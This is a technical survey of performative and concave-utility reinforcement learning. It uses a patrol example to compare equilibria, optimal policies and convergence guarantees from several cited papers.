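With several states, a small local gap can hide a large global one. Mandal proves this with a chain of H stages. At each stage the agent goes left or right. One direction is always safe, and the other ends the episode without reward with probability 2ε. Only an agent that survives every stage earns anything. The co-player reads the policy and decides which direction is dangerous throughout the chain, choosing whichever makes the policy less likely to survive. (Mandal credits the AI model Fable 5 with generating the example.)

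With ten stages and ε = 0.1, the dangerous direction is fatal 20 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent uses an equal mixture of two policies, one that goes left slightly more than half the time at every stage and one that goes left slightly less than half the time. The co-player makes left dangerous for the first policy and right dangerous for the second. Averaged over the mixture, each direction is dangerous half the time, so changing the choice at one stage gains nothing. The local gap approaches zero as both policies approach even mixing.

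These policies survive about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A policy that always went left would always survive in one of the two environments and would survive about 11 per cent of the time in the other, for an average of 55 per cent. It does better because it takes the safe direction either at every stage or at none, whereas a policy that mixes at each stage is almost sure to take the dangerous direction several times.

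No other mixture closes this gap. In either environment, the average survival rate of "always left" and "always right" is 55 per cent, so against any mixture at least one of them survives at least that often. But no policy survives more than 35 per cent of the time in the environment the co-player picks for it. Farina and Perdomo's result for prediction therefore doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning when the co-player can change transitions freely.

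The example requires at least two stages, because with only one, "always left" and "always right" survive 90 per cent of the time on average, as often as even mixing.

### How far the global gap can fall

Mandal gets a global guarantee by limiting how much the co-player can change the transition probabilities. At every state and action, the next-state probabilities must stay within a total distance ε_P of some reference values. They may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way.

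For this case the learner uses Hedge without the weights w(s). The global gap of its mixture is then at most

√(ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)² + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

More deployments shrink the first term but not the second, so the bound can't fall below the second term, which is 900ε_P at γ = 0.9. Since no gap can exceed 10, the guarantee is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.011.

If the co-player makes a prediction but doesn't act on it, the transitions never change, so ε_P is 0 and the floor disappears. A learner whose rewards depend on that prediction in any way, even discontinuously, can therefore reach a globally stable mixture, as long as the prediction doesn't affect where the learner's actions lead.

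Mandal says that learners that see only sampled runs cannot reduce the gap below a floor proportional to ε_P, but the proof covers only learners with limited data. It uses a problem in which one hidden action is slightly better than the rest when the agent takes it less than half the time, and slightly worse otherwise. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.01, the proof applies up to about 8,300 sampled runs. A learner with more data could find the hidden action. It could then leave almost no gap by mixing two policies equally, one that takes the action just under half the time and one that takes it just over half the time.

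The survival chain sets a permanent lower bound on the gap, because no mixture of any kind can get below it, but this bound is much lower than the guarantee. At ε_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a twenty-stage chain keeps a gap of at least 0.005, while the guarantee allows a gap of up to 9. The true limit could lie anywhere between them. Mandal also leaves open whether a single learning rule can achieve both the local and the global guarantee.

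### Why a stable mixture is weaker than a settled policy

When regularised retraining converges, the learner has one policy and no reason to change it, at least by its regularised objective. A mixture of policies, however, can be stable even when none of the policies in it is. One example is an equal mixture of always rock, always paper and always scissors in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent matches whichever policy the agent draws, so every game is a draw and the mixture earns 0. Any single fixed action would win, draw and lose a third of the time each, for an average of −3. The mixture is therefore globally stable, although none of its three policies is stable. A learner can cycle through them forever while its history counts as a stable mixture.

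The mixture is also different from the average policy, which is even mixing and earns −3.

To use a stable mixture, the learner has to store many old policies and draw one for each episode. The co-player also has to respond to each draw as it did during training. A co-player that adapts gradually won't do this, because its behaviour also depends on which policies came before. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but the guarantee then applies only to the sequence of models the learner deployed, not to a mixture it could deploy again.

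## A patroller whose visits are forecast

When other people forecast a learner's behaviour but can't change where its actions lead, the learner can often reach an equilibrium by maximising a single function. Suppose a patroller spends each shift at site A or site B, and offenders know how often she visits each. If she spends a share p of her shifts at A, the rewards are

r(A) = 3 − 2p and r(B) = 2p.

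A visit that nobody expected would be worth 3 at A and 2 at B. At each site, the reward falls by twice the predicted frequency of visits there, which is p at A and 1 − p at B.

Site A is better by 3 − 4p, so the only equilibrium is p = 0.75, where both sites earn 1.5. Her average payoff is

J = p(3 − 2p) + (1 − p)·2p = 5p − 4p²,

which is highest at p = 0.625, where it is 1.5625.

| Share of shifts at A | Reward at A | Reward at B | Payoff J | Direct gradient | Total gradient |
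|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

At the best policy, A still pays 0.5 more than B, so a learner that follows its rewards goes to A more often and ends up at 0.75. It ignores that each extra visit to A makes all its visits to A less surprising and all its visits to B more surprising. Because most of its visits are to A, the loss there outweighs the gain at B.

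The equilibrium maximises a different function, F, whose slope is 3 − 4p. With λ_A and λ_B for the shares of time at the two sites, the two functions are

F = 3λ_A + 2λ_B − (λ_A² + λ_B²)

J = 3λ_A + 2λ_B − 2(λ_A² + λ_B²).

The derivatives of F are 3 − 2λ_A and 2 − 2λ_B, which are the rewards at A and B, so r = ∇F. Both functions subtract a penalty for concentrating visits at one site, but the penalty in F is half as large. A patroller who follows her rewards therefore behaves as if being predictable hurt her half as much as it does. The gift-giver whose chocolates cost more than flowers was in the same position, which is why her equilibrium was twice as far from an even mixture as her best policy.

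### Objectives that depend on how often

A patroller may also have to travel between sites, so where she can go next depends on where she is now. Her frequencies are then an occupancy measure λ(s, a), the discounted share of time she spends taking action a in state s. (These shares add up to 1, unlike the discounted counts in Mandal and colleagues' version.) In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent maximises Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in λ. A general-utility MDP replaces this sum with a function F(λ) that need not be linear.

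*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) gives examples in which F encourages safety, exploration or imitation. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2022) derives the matching rewards. In the table, ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and the "excess" is how far an average cost exceeds its limit, or zero if it doesn't.

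| Aim | F | Reward ∇F |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ordinary rewards | Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a) | r(s, a) |
| Spread visits over all states | −Σ ρ(s) ln ρ(s) | −ln ρ(s) − 1 |
| Match target frequencies ρ* | −Σ ρ(s) ln(ρ(s)/ρ*(s)) | ln(ρ*(s)/ρ(s)) − 1 |
| Collect rewards while limiting a cost c(s, a) | Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a) − (k/2)·excess² | r(s, a) − k·c(s, a)·excess |

In the second and third rows, a state gives more reward the less often the agent visits it, as the patroller's sites do. But a designer chose these objectives, whereas the patroller's F results from what offenders expect.

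F records how often she visits a site but not when, so it is the right function only when the forecasts are about frequencies. Like the gift-giver who alternated, a patroller on a strict rotation of three shifts at A and one at B does worse if others know the pattern, earning 0.75 per shift instead of 1.5.

### Why a fixed reward can't replace F

Suppose a designer wants the patroller to settle at p = 0.75 and pays her fixed amounts for visits to A and B. As with the gift-giver, fixed payments can't make a mixture better than every pure policy, so nothing would keep her at 0.75.

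Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove that this problem can arise for any agent with a nonlinear objective. For every fixed reward on states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal. But when F is the entropy of the agent's visits, for example, it may be that no deterministic policy is optimal. No fixed reward can then have the same set of best policies as F. (The reward that is "enough" in their title changes during learning.)

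The same fact misleads anyone trying to infer the patroller's rewards from her behaviour. An unexpected visit is worth 50% more at A than at B, but an observer who sees her spend three quarters of her shifts at A and assumes fixed rewards would conclude that the two sites are equally valuable. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) shows that standard methods of inferring rewards don't directly apply to agents like her, and uses game theory to work out which rewards are consistent with their behaviour.

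Q-learning also no longer has a well-defined value function to estimate, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The Bellman equation, on which value-based methods rely, gives each state a value that depends only on what can happen from there on. But the value of visiting B tonight depends on how often the patroller goes there on all her other shifts, including past ones. A learner can still calculate values if it temporarily treats the current rewards as fixed.

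### A policy gradient with a changing reward

That is how the policy gradient works for general utilities. By the chain rule, a small change of policy changes F by

Σ (∂F/∂λ(s, a)) × (change in λ(s, a)).

If an ordinary agent had fixed rewards z(s, a), its return would change by Σ z(s, a) × (change in λ(s, a)). The two sums are equal if z is ∇F at the current policy. So the learner sets its rewards to ∇F(λ), takes an ordinary policy-gradient step as if those rewards were fixed, and then recalculates them. The slope of F with respect to π(a|s) is the share of time spent in s multiplied by Q(s, a), where Q uses the current ∇F as its reward.

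The formula needs no term for how the rewards change with the policy, because the learner is increasing F, not J, the total of the patroller's rewards. When r = ∇F, the direct gradient of J is the complete gradient of F, so REINFORCE follows a consistent objective here even though it leaves out part of the slope of J.

An agent pursuing a designer's F has to know its own occupancy measure to calculate its rewards, and estimating that distribution takes a lot of data when there are many states. The patroller doesn't need to make this estimate because offenders' forecasts already determine what she earns at each site.

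Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating the occupancy measure directly by using the Fenchel dual, which rewrites F in terms of possible rewards. For the patroller it gives

F = min over x and y of xλ_A + yλ_B + (3 − x)²/4 + (2 − y)²/4.

We can read x and y as rewards set by an opponent who wants to keep the total low but is penalized for moving them away from 3 and 2. The opponent's best choices are x = 3 − 2λ_A and y = 2 − 2λ_B, the rewards we started with. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy gradient is the solution of a similar problem, which the learner can solve approximately from sampled episodes. With n episodes, the typical error is proportional to 1/√n.

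### Why the learner doesn't get stuck

Even when F is concave in λ, it is usually not concave in the policy. Suppose the patroller leaves A with probability x after each shift there, and leaves B with probability y. Her long-run share of time at A is y/(x + y), which is not linear in either probability. Gradient methods can get stuck at a poor local maximum in problems that aren't concave.

They can't get stuck here, because the occupancy measures themselves form a convex set. Take any current λ and the best one, λ*. Moving a fraction ε of the way from λ to λ* gives another possible occupancy measure, and concavity implies

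F((1 − ε)λ + ελ*) ≥ (1 − ε)F(λ) + εF(λ*).

So if λ isn't already optimal, a small move towards λ* raises F. If the agent visits every state often enough, a small change in its policy can produce that move. Every point where no small change helps is therefore a global maximum.

Zhang and colleagues use this hidden concavity to prove that their method converges to the best policy for F. After t steps the shortfall in F is of order 1/t, and it shrinks exponentially when F is strongly concave. These results are for policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state.

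The best policy may not be unique, because different routines can produce the same visit frequencies, and in the patroller's case concavity determines only the frequencies. For example, leaving A 10 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent gives p = 0.75, and so does leaving them 20 and 60 per cent of the time.

### One patroller or a large population

Geist and colleagues show that maximising a concave F is equivalent to finding an equilibrium of a mean-field game, which has a very large population of identical agents, each too small to affect the population's overall behaviour. In the patrol example, thousands of patrollers on the same night, 75 per cent of them at A, replace one patroller over many shifts. Each patroller treats the crowd's distribution as fixed, just as the prediction is held fixed in the test for a psychological equilibrium.

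For rewards of the form r = ∇F, the game passes the monotonicity test used earlier for rock-paper-scissors if and only if F is concave. In that case, the policies that maximise F are exactly the Nash equilibria, so learning an equilibrium means maximising a concave function over occupancy measures.

But a maximum of F need not maximise the payoff. A planner who controlled all the patrollers would maximise J by sending 62.5 per cent of them to A. Geist and colleagues mention this problem, known as mean-field control, as another possible use of general-utility methods. A designer who knows how forecasts affect rewards could train the patroller on ∇J, rewarding her with 3 − 4λ_A at A and 2 − 4λ_B at B. At the best policy, p = 0.625, both rewards are 0.5, so she has no reason to change it.

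This works because J is concave too. When rewards are linear in the forecast, J is concave exactly when the rewards pass the monotonicity test, so any such game with a concave F also has a concave J.

### Fictitious play and other methods

Under fictitious play, the patroller goes to A when the share of her past visits made to A is below 0.75, and to B when it is above. She soon makes about three visits to A for each visit to B, so the share approaches 0.75 even though no single choice is a mixture.

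Geist and colleagues show that fictitious play in these games is a version of Frank–Wolfe, a standard method for maximising a concave function. At each step, Frank–Wolfe finds the point that would be best if the gradient stayed fixed, then moves part of the way towards it. Here that point is the best response to the current rewards. The guarantees for Frank–Wolfe therefore give a convergence rate for fictitious play, provided the rewards don't change too sharply with λ. Geist and colleagues prove this rate for an average that gives later rounds more weight.

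Zahavy and colleagues instead treat learning as a game against the reward-setting opponent in the Fenchel dual. The policy player can be any learner with low regret, including one that makes a single ordinary update each round rather than finding a best response, as long as the opponent also has low regret.

| Method | What converges | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | The current policy | Shortfall in F of order 1/t |
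| Fictitious play (Geist and colleagues) | The average occupancy measure | Shortfall in F of order 1/T; possible gain from deviating of order 1/√T |
| Game against a reward-setter (Zahavy and colleagues) | The average occupancy measure | Shortfall in F of order 1/√K |

Here t, T and K count rounds. The patroller's gain from deviating is at most 8/√(T + 1) + 8/(T + 1). After 10,000 rounds, this bound guarantees only that she could gain no more than about 0.08 per shift by changing her policy while the forecast stays fixed. In practice she does much better, because by then her average is within a fraction of a per cent of 0.75.

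Geist and colleagues also tested online mirror descent, which adds up each action's estimated values over all rounds and applies softmax to the totals. It only evaluates the current policy, whereas fictitious play solves for a new best one. They compared the two in a four-room grid on four tasks: visiting squares evenly, matching a target distribution, respecting a constraint and balancing three rewards. With about the same number of policy evaluations, mirror descent raised F faster and left less to gain from deviating.

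The possible gain from deviating is a useful measure because it is zero at the best achievable policy, even when the maximum of F is unknown. In the second task, for example, the target distribution was spread over disconnected areas, so no agent could match it exactly. But both methods had an exact model of the grid, so the experiment didn't test how sampling errors affect them. The convergence proof that Geist and colleagues cite for mirror descent also applies to a continuous-time version. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* proves a rate of order 1/√K for a related method.

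Some of these methods converge only on average, and drawing a whole policy at random doesn't keep the patroller unpredictable if offenders learn which one was drawn. Suppose she chose "always A" for the whole year with probability 0.75 and "always B" otherwise. Once offenders found out which, she would earn 1 in an A year and 0 in a B year, an average of 0.75. She can get the equilibrium payoff of 1.5 by converting the average occupancy measure into one policy that randomises between actions at every shift.

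### When F isn't concave or doesn't exist

Suppose the patroller's job is to take reports from residents, who come to meet her where they expect her. The rewards might then be 3 + 2λ_A at A and 2 + 2λ_B at B. They are still the gradient of a function, but the function is now convex. The reward at A is higher by 4p − 1, so a learner that starts below p = 0.25 ends up always going to B and earns 4, while one that starts above it ends up always going to A and earns 5. Both outcomes are equilibria, and as with the guilt-averse trustee, the starting point determines which one the learner reaches.

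Without concavity, Zahavy and colleagues' method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value. They compare two well-known algorithms, one for imitating an expert and one for discovering varied skills, that use the same measure of how much several policies' visits differ. Minimising this measure, as in imitation, is a problem of the tractable kind, but maximising it to get varied skills is not.

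Rewards may also not be the gradient of any function F. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the effects of different predictions lack the symmetry that a gradient requires, so the learner has no F to increase and spirals away from the equilibrium.

Learning can still converge without F, even though the learner is then not maximising any function. Suppose patrols at each of three sites drive some offenders on to the next site, from A to B, B to C and C to A. Visits to A then raise the reward at B, but not the other way round. If each site's reward falls by 2 for each unit of its own predicted frequency and rises by 1 for each unit of the previous site's, the rewards pass the monotonicity test, so the gradual learning rules that Hofbauer and Sandholm studied converge.

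When only the rewards respond, J equals Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a, λ), so it is always a function of λ. The best policy therefore always solves a general-utility problem, though that problem may not be concave. The equilibrium solves such a problem only if the rewards are a gradient.

### Large state spaces

All these methods become impractical if they have to store a number for every street corner in a city. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe states and actions by a modest number of known features instead. In their main setting, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is

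φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. The learner repeats five steps:

1. It runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. It estimates M from the data.
3. It uses this estimate to work out how often the policy visits each state and action, and sets the rewards to ∇F.
4. It evaluates each action, adding a bonus where it has seen few transitions.
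5. It makes a policy-gradient update that favours the actions with higher values.

The bonus matters because a patroller who has rarely taken a road may underestimate the value of the places it leads to. Zhang et al. and Geist et al. avoid the problem of exploration by assuming accurate values for every state and action.

If the learner collects fresh data for every update, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs to get within ε of the best F, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Lin and colleagues reduce this to the order of 1/ε² by reusing runs from earlier policies, so halving the error takes four times as much data. They work backwards through the recorded transitions to estimate how often the current policy would visit each place. A further error remains that depends on how well the chosen class of policies can represent the updates. The 1/ε² figure also holds for linear MDPs,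 a more general setting in which each next state has its own unknown list of coefficients.

These rates match the known ones for ordinary reinforcement learning with linear features, so by this measure a concave objective needs no more data than fixed rewards. But the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all those the learner has used, so the problem of offenders finding out which policy the patroller drew returns. The theory also assumes that the environment's transitions don't respond to the learner.

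### Gradients that count the learner's own effect

Offenders who know a patroller's habits might block the road she usually takes. The set of possible occupancy measures then changes with her policy, so maximising F or J over a fixed set no longer makes sense. Rewards can also depend on the policy in ways that frequencies don't capture. For example, offenders who see where she is tonight can forecast her next move from there. In such cases, to find the performatively optimal policy, a learner has to maximise V(π, π), its return in the environment its own policy creates.

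Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, divide the gradient of this return into three parts. One is the usual policy gradient with the environment fixed. Another is the average change in the rewards. At p = 0.75, for example, the patroller's usual gradient is 0, but moving towards A changes her rewards at the rate 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1, so the total gradient is −1. The remaining part is the effect of changed transitions, which is the average of

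Σ γᵗ⁺¹ V(sₜ₊₁) ∇log P_π(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

This part is positive if the policy change makes valuable next states more likely.

The theorem in *Performative Policy Gradient* mistakenly weights the transition term by the advantage of the current state and action instead. That advantage doesn't depend on the next state, and the changes in the next-state probabilities sum to zero, so the term averages to zero. The algorithm avoids the problem because it estimates the advantage from the rewards that actually follow, which do depend on the next state.

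To use the algorithm, the learner must know or estimate how rewards and transition probabilities change with its policy. A patroller would need a model of how offenders respond to her. Without one, she could see that a road was blocked but not how much her own habits had contributed to the blockage.

Basu and colleagues assume that these responses are smooth, and prove that the algorithm's return falls short of the best return by at most ε more than a certain gap, after a number of steps of order S·A²/(ε²(1 − γ)³), for S states and A actions. For one family of environments, the gap is R/(1 − γ), where rewards lie between −R and R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10, and the gap is 10. In their more general result, the gap shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive to the policy. So the claim that the algorithm converges to performatively optimal policies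 holds only approximately, and the approximation is good only when the learner has little effect on its environment.

The experiment is more encouraging. In a grid world, the new learner's return rose from about 0 to about 18 over 1,000 rounds, or to 11 with entropy regularisation, averaged over 20 runs. The return stayed near 0 with a retraining method from Mandal and colleagues and improved little with the mixed version from Rank and colleagues. But those methods are designed for stability, and the one from Mandal and colleagues achieved it almost perfectly, while the new learner's occupancy measure was still changing from round to round at the end.

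### Learning from whole-policy comparisons

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a model of the response. The learner picks a random direction, deploys one policy slightly to each side of its current one, and compares the returns once the environment has responded to each. If the patroller is at p = 0.75, she can try 0.7 and 0.8, which earn 1.54 and 1.44. The return falls by 0.10 as p rises by 0.1, a slope of −1, so she should go to A less often. If she had compared the rewards at the two sites instead, she would have stayed at 0.75.

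With many states, the learner averages its gradient estimates over many random directions. It then moves its policy a small step towards the actions with the highest estimated gradients, so the method is another version of Frank–Wolfe. The learner keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, partly so that it can test policies on both sides of the current one.

Chen and Huang prove that this method reaches a performatively optimal policy under four main conditions:

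- The environment responds smoothly to the policy.
- Small changes of policy have limited effects.
- Every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in each state.
- The objective includes an entropy bonus that is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

Under these conditions, a policy is globally optimal for the regularised objective if no small change can improve it. A stronger bonus can't always satisfy the last condition because it also magnifies the effect of changing transitions, so the environment's transitions must not be too sensitive in the first place.

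The condition on the bonus can be much stricter than necessary. For the patroller, with γ = 0 and rewards divided by 3 to fit between 0 and 1, the condition requires a bonus strength of about 3.8. The regularised optimum is then p ≈ 0.52, which earns about 1.52 in the original units, slightly more than the equilibrium. But the patroller could have reached the true optimum, p = 0.625, without any bonus because J is already concave.

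The comparisons also need a lot of data. Getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, ignoring logarithms, and the error in each evaluation must be of order ε². If that error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, each evaluation needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. The total is then on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples, so halving ε would take about 256 times as much data.

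Chen and Huang tested their method in an environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action is the probability that the policy chooses it. Being predictable therefore increases the agent's reward, unlike in the patroller's case. Both their learner and repeated retraining started with a policy that chooses every action equally often. Under that policy, all actions earn the same reward and lead to the same next states, so retraining stayed there, while their learner found better policies.

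Retraining was bound to give this result because it started at a performatively stable policy, where a retrained learner has no reason to move. By symmetry, the total gradient there is also zero. The paper's learner could still leave because it moves towards the action with the highest estimated gradient, however small, so tiny estimation errors were enough to move it.

The example also doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem. With the entropy bonus included, the even policy is worth about 18.9, but always taking one particular action is worth 20. The gradient is therefore zero at a policy that isn't optimal, which the theorem rules out when its conditions hold.

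## Several learners who predict one another

Most of the learners so far had co-players who only predicted them or reacted to them. Suppose instead that two patrollers cover sites A and B, both are learning, and offenders forecast both. Let m be the average of their predicted shares of shifts at A, and keep the earlier rewards with m in place of p:

r(A) = 3 − 2m and r(B) = 2m.

With the forecasts fixed, A is better by 3 − 4m, so a psychological equilibrium requires only that the average, m, be 0.75. If both patrollers follow the direct gradient in equal steps from 0.5 and 0.9, they end up at 0.55 and 0.95, and each earns 1.5.

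A patroller might instead account for how her own visits affect the forecasts, while taking her colleague's policy as given. The slope of patroller 1's payoff is then 4 − 4p₁ − 2p₂, and patroller 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. Both slopes are zero when each patroller spends two thirds of her shifts at A. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which forecasts follow the policies, and each patroller's payoff is about 1.56. With N patrollers, the equilibrium share of shifts at A is (3N + 2)/(4N + 4).

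| Number of patrollers | Share at A in the Nash equilibrium | Payoff per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.563 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.556 |
| 10 | 0.727 | 1.521 |
| Very many | 0.75 | 1.5 |

As the number of patrollers grows, each one moves the average forecast less, so the Nash equilibrium approaches the psychological equilibrium. A planner who controlled all the patrollers would still choose 0.625.

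### When no small change helps, no change helps

In a Markov game, several players act at once and their joint action determines the next state. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Markov Games*, let each player's payoff be any concave function of that player's own occupancy measure, so the players can have the kinds of aims that a general-utility MDP allows a single agent. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, let the payoff depend on everyone's occupancy measures:

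uᵢ = Fᵢ(λ₁, …, λ_N, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. They assume that Fᵢ is jointly concave in all the occupancy measures, and that every policy visits every state.

Their main tool is per-agent gradient domination. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the most that player i can gain by any change of policy is at most

C × (the largest gain that player i's gradient predicts).

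The constant C depends on how often a best response visits each state compared with the current policy. With ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, C is at most 100.

The proof first uses the concavity of Fᵢ to show that the true gain from a deviation is no larger than the gain in an ordinary problem whose rewards are the current gradient of Fᵢ. It then holds the other players fixed, which makes that problem a Markov decision process, where a similar inequality is already known.

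Suppose each player takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest valid policy. If this leaves every player's policy unchanged, no player can gain to first order by changing its own policy, so by gradient domination no player can gain at all. The fixed points of this procedure are exactly the Nash equilibria. Because the procedure is a continuous map from the set of policies to itself, it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, so an equilibrium exists.

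Gemp and colleagues had already proved, with a harder argument, that an equilibrium exists. The usual proof needs each player's best responses to form a convex set. In this setting, they form one when written as occupancy measures but not when written as policies, so Gemp and colleagues use the weaker property that the set of best-response policies can be shrunk continuously to a point.

Learners do not always converge to a fixed point. In Matching Pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, simultaneous gradient steps of a fixed size spiral away from the only equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues therefore search for an equilibrium directly. Their algorithm adjusts all the policies together to reduce an upper bound on what any player could gain by deviating. It starts with an entropy bonus and gradually removes it. The algorithm has no convergence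 guarantee, because the bound can have poor local minima. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it found policies close to observed human play. These policies gave each player a higher reward than the human play did, and the possible gain from deviating was about a thousandth as large.

### Potential games

Learning is easier when the game has a potential, a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. The two patrollers have one:

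Φ = 4p₁ + 4p₂ − 2p₁² − 2p₂² − 2p₁p₂.

When each patroller follows the gradient of her own payoff, together they climb Φ, which is highest when both shares are two thirds.

Barakat and colleagues prove that in any such game with smooth payoffs, independent gradient steps drive the largest possible gain from deviating to zero. To bring its average over the rounds down to ε takes at most

32C²β(Φ_max − Φ_min)/((1 − γ)²ε²)

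rounds, where β measures how quickly the gradients change. Halving ε thus takes four times as many rounds. The bound grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions, whereas a central learner choosing joint actions would face their product. If the players must estimate gradients from samples, halving ε takes about 16 times as much data when they can restart a simulator from any state, and 32 times as much when they can only run their current policies.

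Few games have a potential, apart from those in which all the players share a payoff. Even if the rewards in every state form a potential game, the whole Markov game may not be one unless the transitions meet further conditions, such as not depending on the players' actions.

The algorithm also needs more information than a psychological learner may have. Each player broadcasts its estimated occupancy measure, and all players use these estimates to calculate the gradient of a known F. Two patrollers who knew how forecasts affect their rewards could reach two thirds this way. If they saw only the rewards at each site, they would follow the direct gradient to an average of 0.75. The theorem is about a different equilibrium from the psychological one, because when a player deviates in a general-utility game, her occupancy measure changes, and so does anything that depends on it, including a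 correct forecast of her.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, the payoff when the prediction is correct is linear in p, so it satisfies the concavity assumption. The only Nash equilibrium in this sense is to take one box.

### Do guilt and reciprocity fit?

Barakat and colleagues give the product λ₁λ₂ as an example of a payoff that their joint concavity assumption excludes. Payoffs that depend on beliefs often contain such products. Patroller 1's payoff is

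4p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁² − 2p₁p₂,

which isn't jointly concave because of its last term.

The exclusion here is only a matter of notation. With a single repeated choice, p₂ is patroller 2's policy, and Fᵢ may depend on it in any smooth way. Patroller 1 can't change p₂, and her payoff is concave in p₁.

With several states, all the players still pass through the same states together, so once the others' policies are fixed, their occupancy measures are linear functions of player i's own. Every game satisfying the joint assumption is therefore already a convex Markov game, although Barakat and colleagues present their class as a strict extension. Gradient domination depends on whether a player's payoff is concave in that player's own occupancy measure while the others' policies stay fixed.

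A product can fail this weaker test when one player controls how long everyone stays somewhere. Suppose player 1 sets the share d of time that both players spend in a room, and the payoff is the share of time player 1 spends working there multiplied by the share player 2 does. If both always work while in the room, each share is d, so the payoff is d², which is convex in d.

Guilt fails the test even with a single choice. Take the trustee with θ = 1 whom the trustor always trusts. When the prediction follows her policy, her payoff is

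J(p) = 14 − 14p + 10p².

This function is convex, with its lowest point at p = 0.7. Gradient ascent that starts above 0.7 leads to always sharing, which earns 10, and no small change improves on it. But always grabbing would earn 14, so always sharing is a fixed point but not a Nash equilibrium. The squared term is 10θp², so the same problem arises for any positive θ. If the trustor trusts only some of the time, this term is smaller but still positive.

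Reciprocity passes. In the earlier game where a second player either takes 9 or gives it away, let q be the predicted probability that she gives. With a reciprocity weight of 1, rewards that fit the threshold given there are

r(give) = 9 − 16q and r(take) = 1 + 16q.

If the first player always hands her the decision and predicts correctly, her payoff is 1 + 24p − 32p². This function is concave and peaks at p = 0.375, where she earns 5.5. At the psychological equilibrium, p = 0.25, both actions earn 5. The convergence theory for general-utility games can therefore cover a reciprocal player, but under it she converges to 0.375 rather than to the psychological equilibrium.

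The difference comes from the sign of the feedback, which curves a guilty player's payoff upward and a reciprocal player's downward.

### Potential games with a responsive environment

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the rewards and transitions depend on the policies that all the players deploy. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating if the environment stays as the current policies have made it. If policies affect the environment only through correct predictions of them, this is a psychological equilibrium for several players, with predictions held fixed when a player considers deviating. The game must have a potential function in each fixed environment, but that function may differ between environments.

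The patrollers' game qualifies, and any pair of policies that averages 0.75 is stable. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the environment reacts to a deviation. If both patrollers are at 0.75 and patroller 1 moves to 0.625, patroller 1 can gain about 0.03 per shift once the forecasts adjust.

Sahitaj and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment responds smoothly, and bound how far it can be from a Nash equilibrium. Let ω_r and ω_p limit how much the rewards and transitions change per unit change in the policies. With S states, a player at a stable equilibrium can gain at most

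δ = (ω_r + γω_p√S/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ)

for each unit of distance between the old policy and the new one. Their theorem gives δ itself as the limit, which leaves out the distance, and the distance can be as large as √(2S). With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the corrected bound is about 1.3, when returns can be at most 10. At sensitivities of 0.01 it exceeds 10 and says nothing.

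The players learn independently, each using its own averaged action values. Sahitaj and colleagues measure progress by "performative regret", which is the largest gain any player could get in each round by deviating while the environment stays fixed, averaged over rounds. If this average is at most ε, the policies in at least one round are within ε of a stable equilibrium. This guarantee, called best-iterate convergence, is weaker than last-iterate convergence because the players may leave that round's policies without knowing how good they were. The average of all the policies may not be stable either, because it would produce its own environment.

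They analyse three gradient methods:

| Method | Type of convergence | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Best iterate | Error term that grows with the environment's response |
| Natural policy gradient, which rescales steps to suit probabilities | Best iterate; also last iterate in the long run | Best actions must keep a minimum probability |
| Natural policy gradient with a penalty for very small probabilities | Best iterate | No minimum probability required |

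The guarantees require on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but their constants differ greatly. At γ = 0.9, the factor that depends on discounting is 10 billion for the ordinary gradient and 10,000 for the natural gradient. For a special class of these games, regularised retraining also converges in the last iterate, at a known rate.

The last-iterate result for the natural gradient can't hold for every strength of response. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors has a potential in each fixed environment, as does every problem with one active player. But with small steps, the natural gradient behaves like replicator dynamics in this game and spirals away from the only equilibrium. Having a potential in each fixed environment doesn't prevent this, because each step the learner takes changes the environment.

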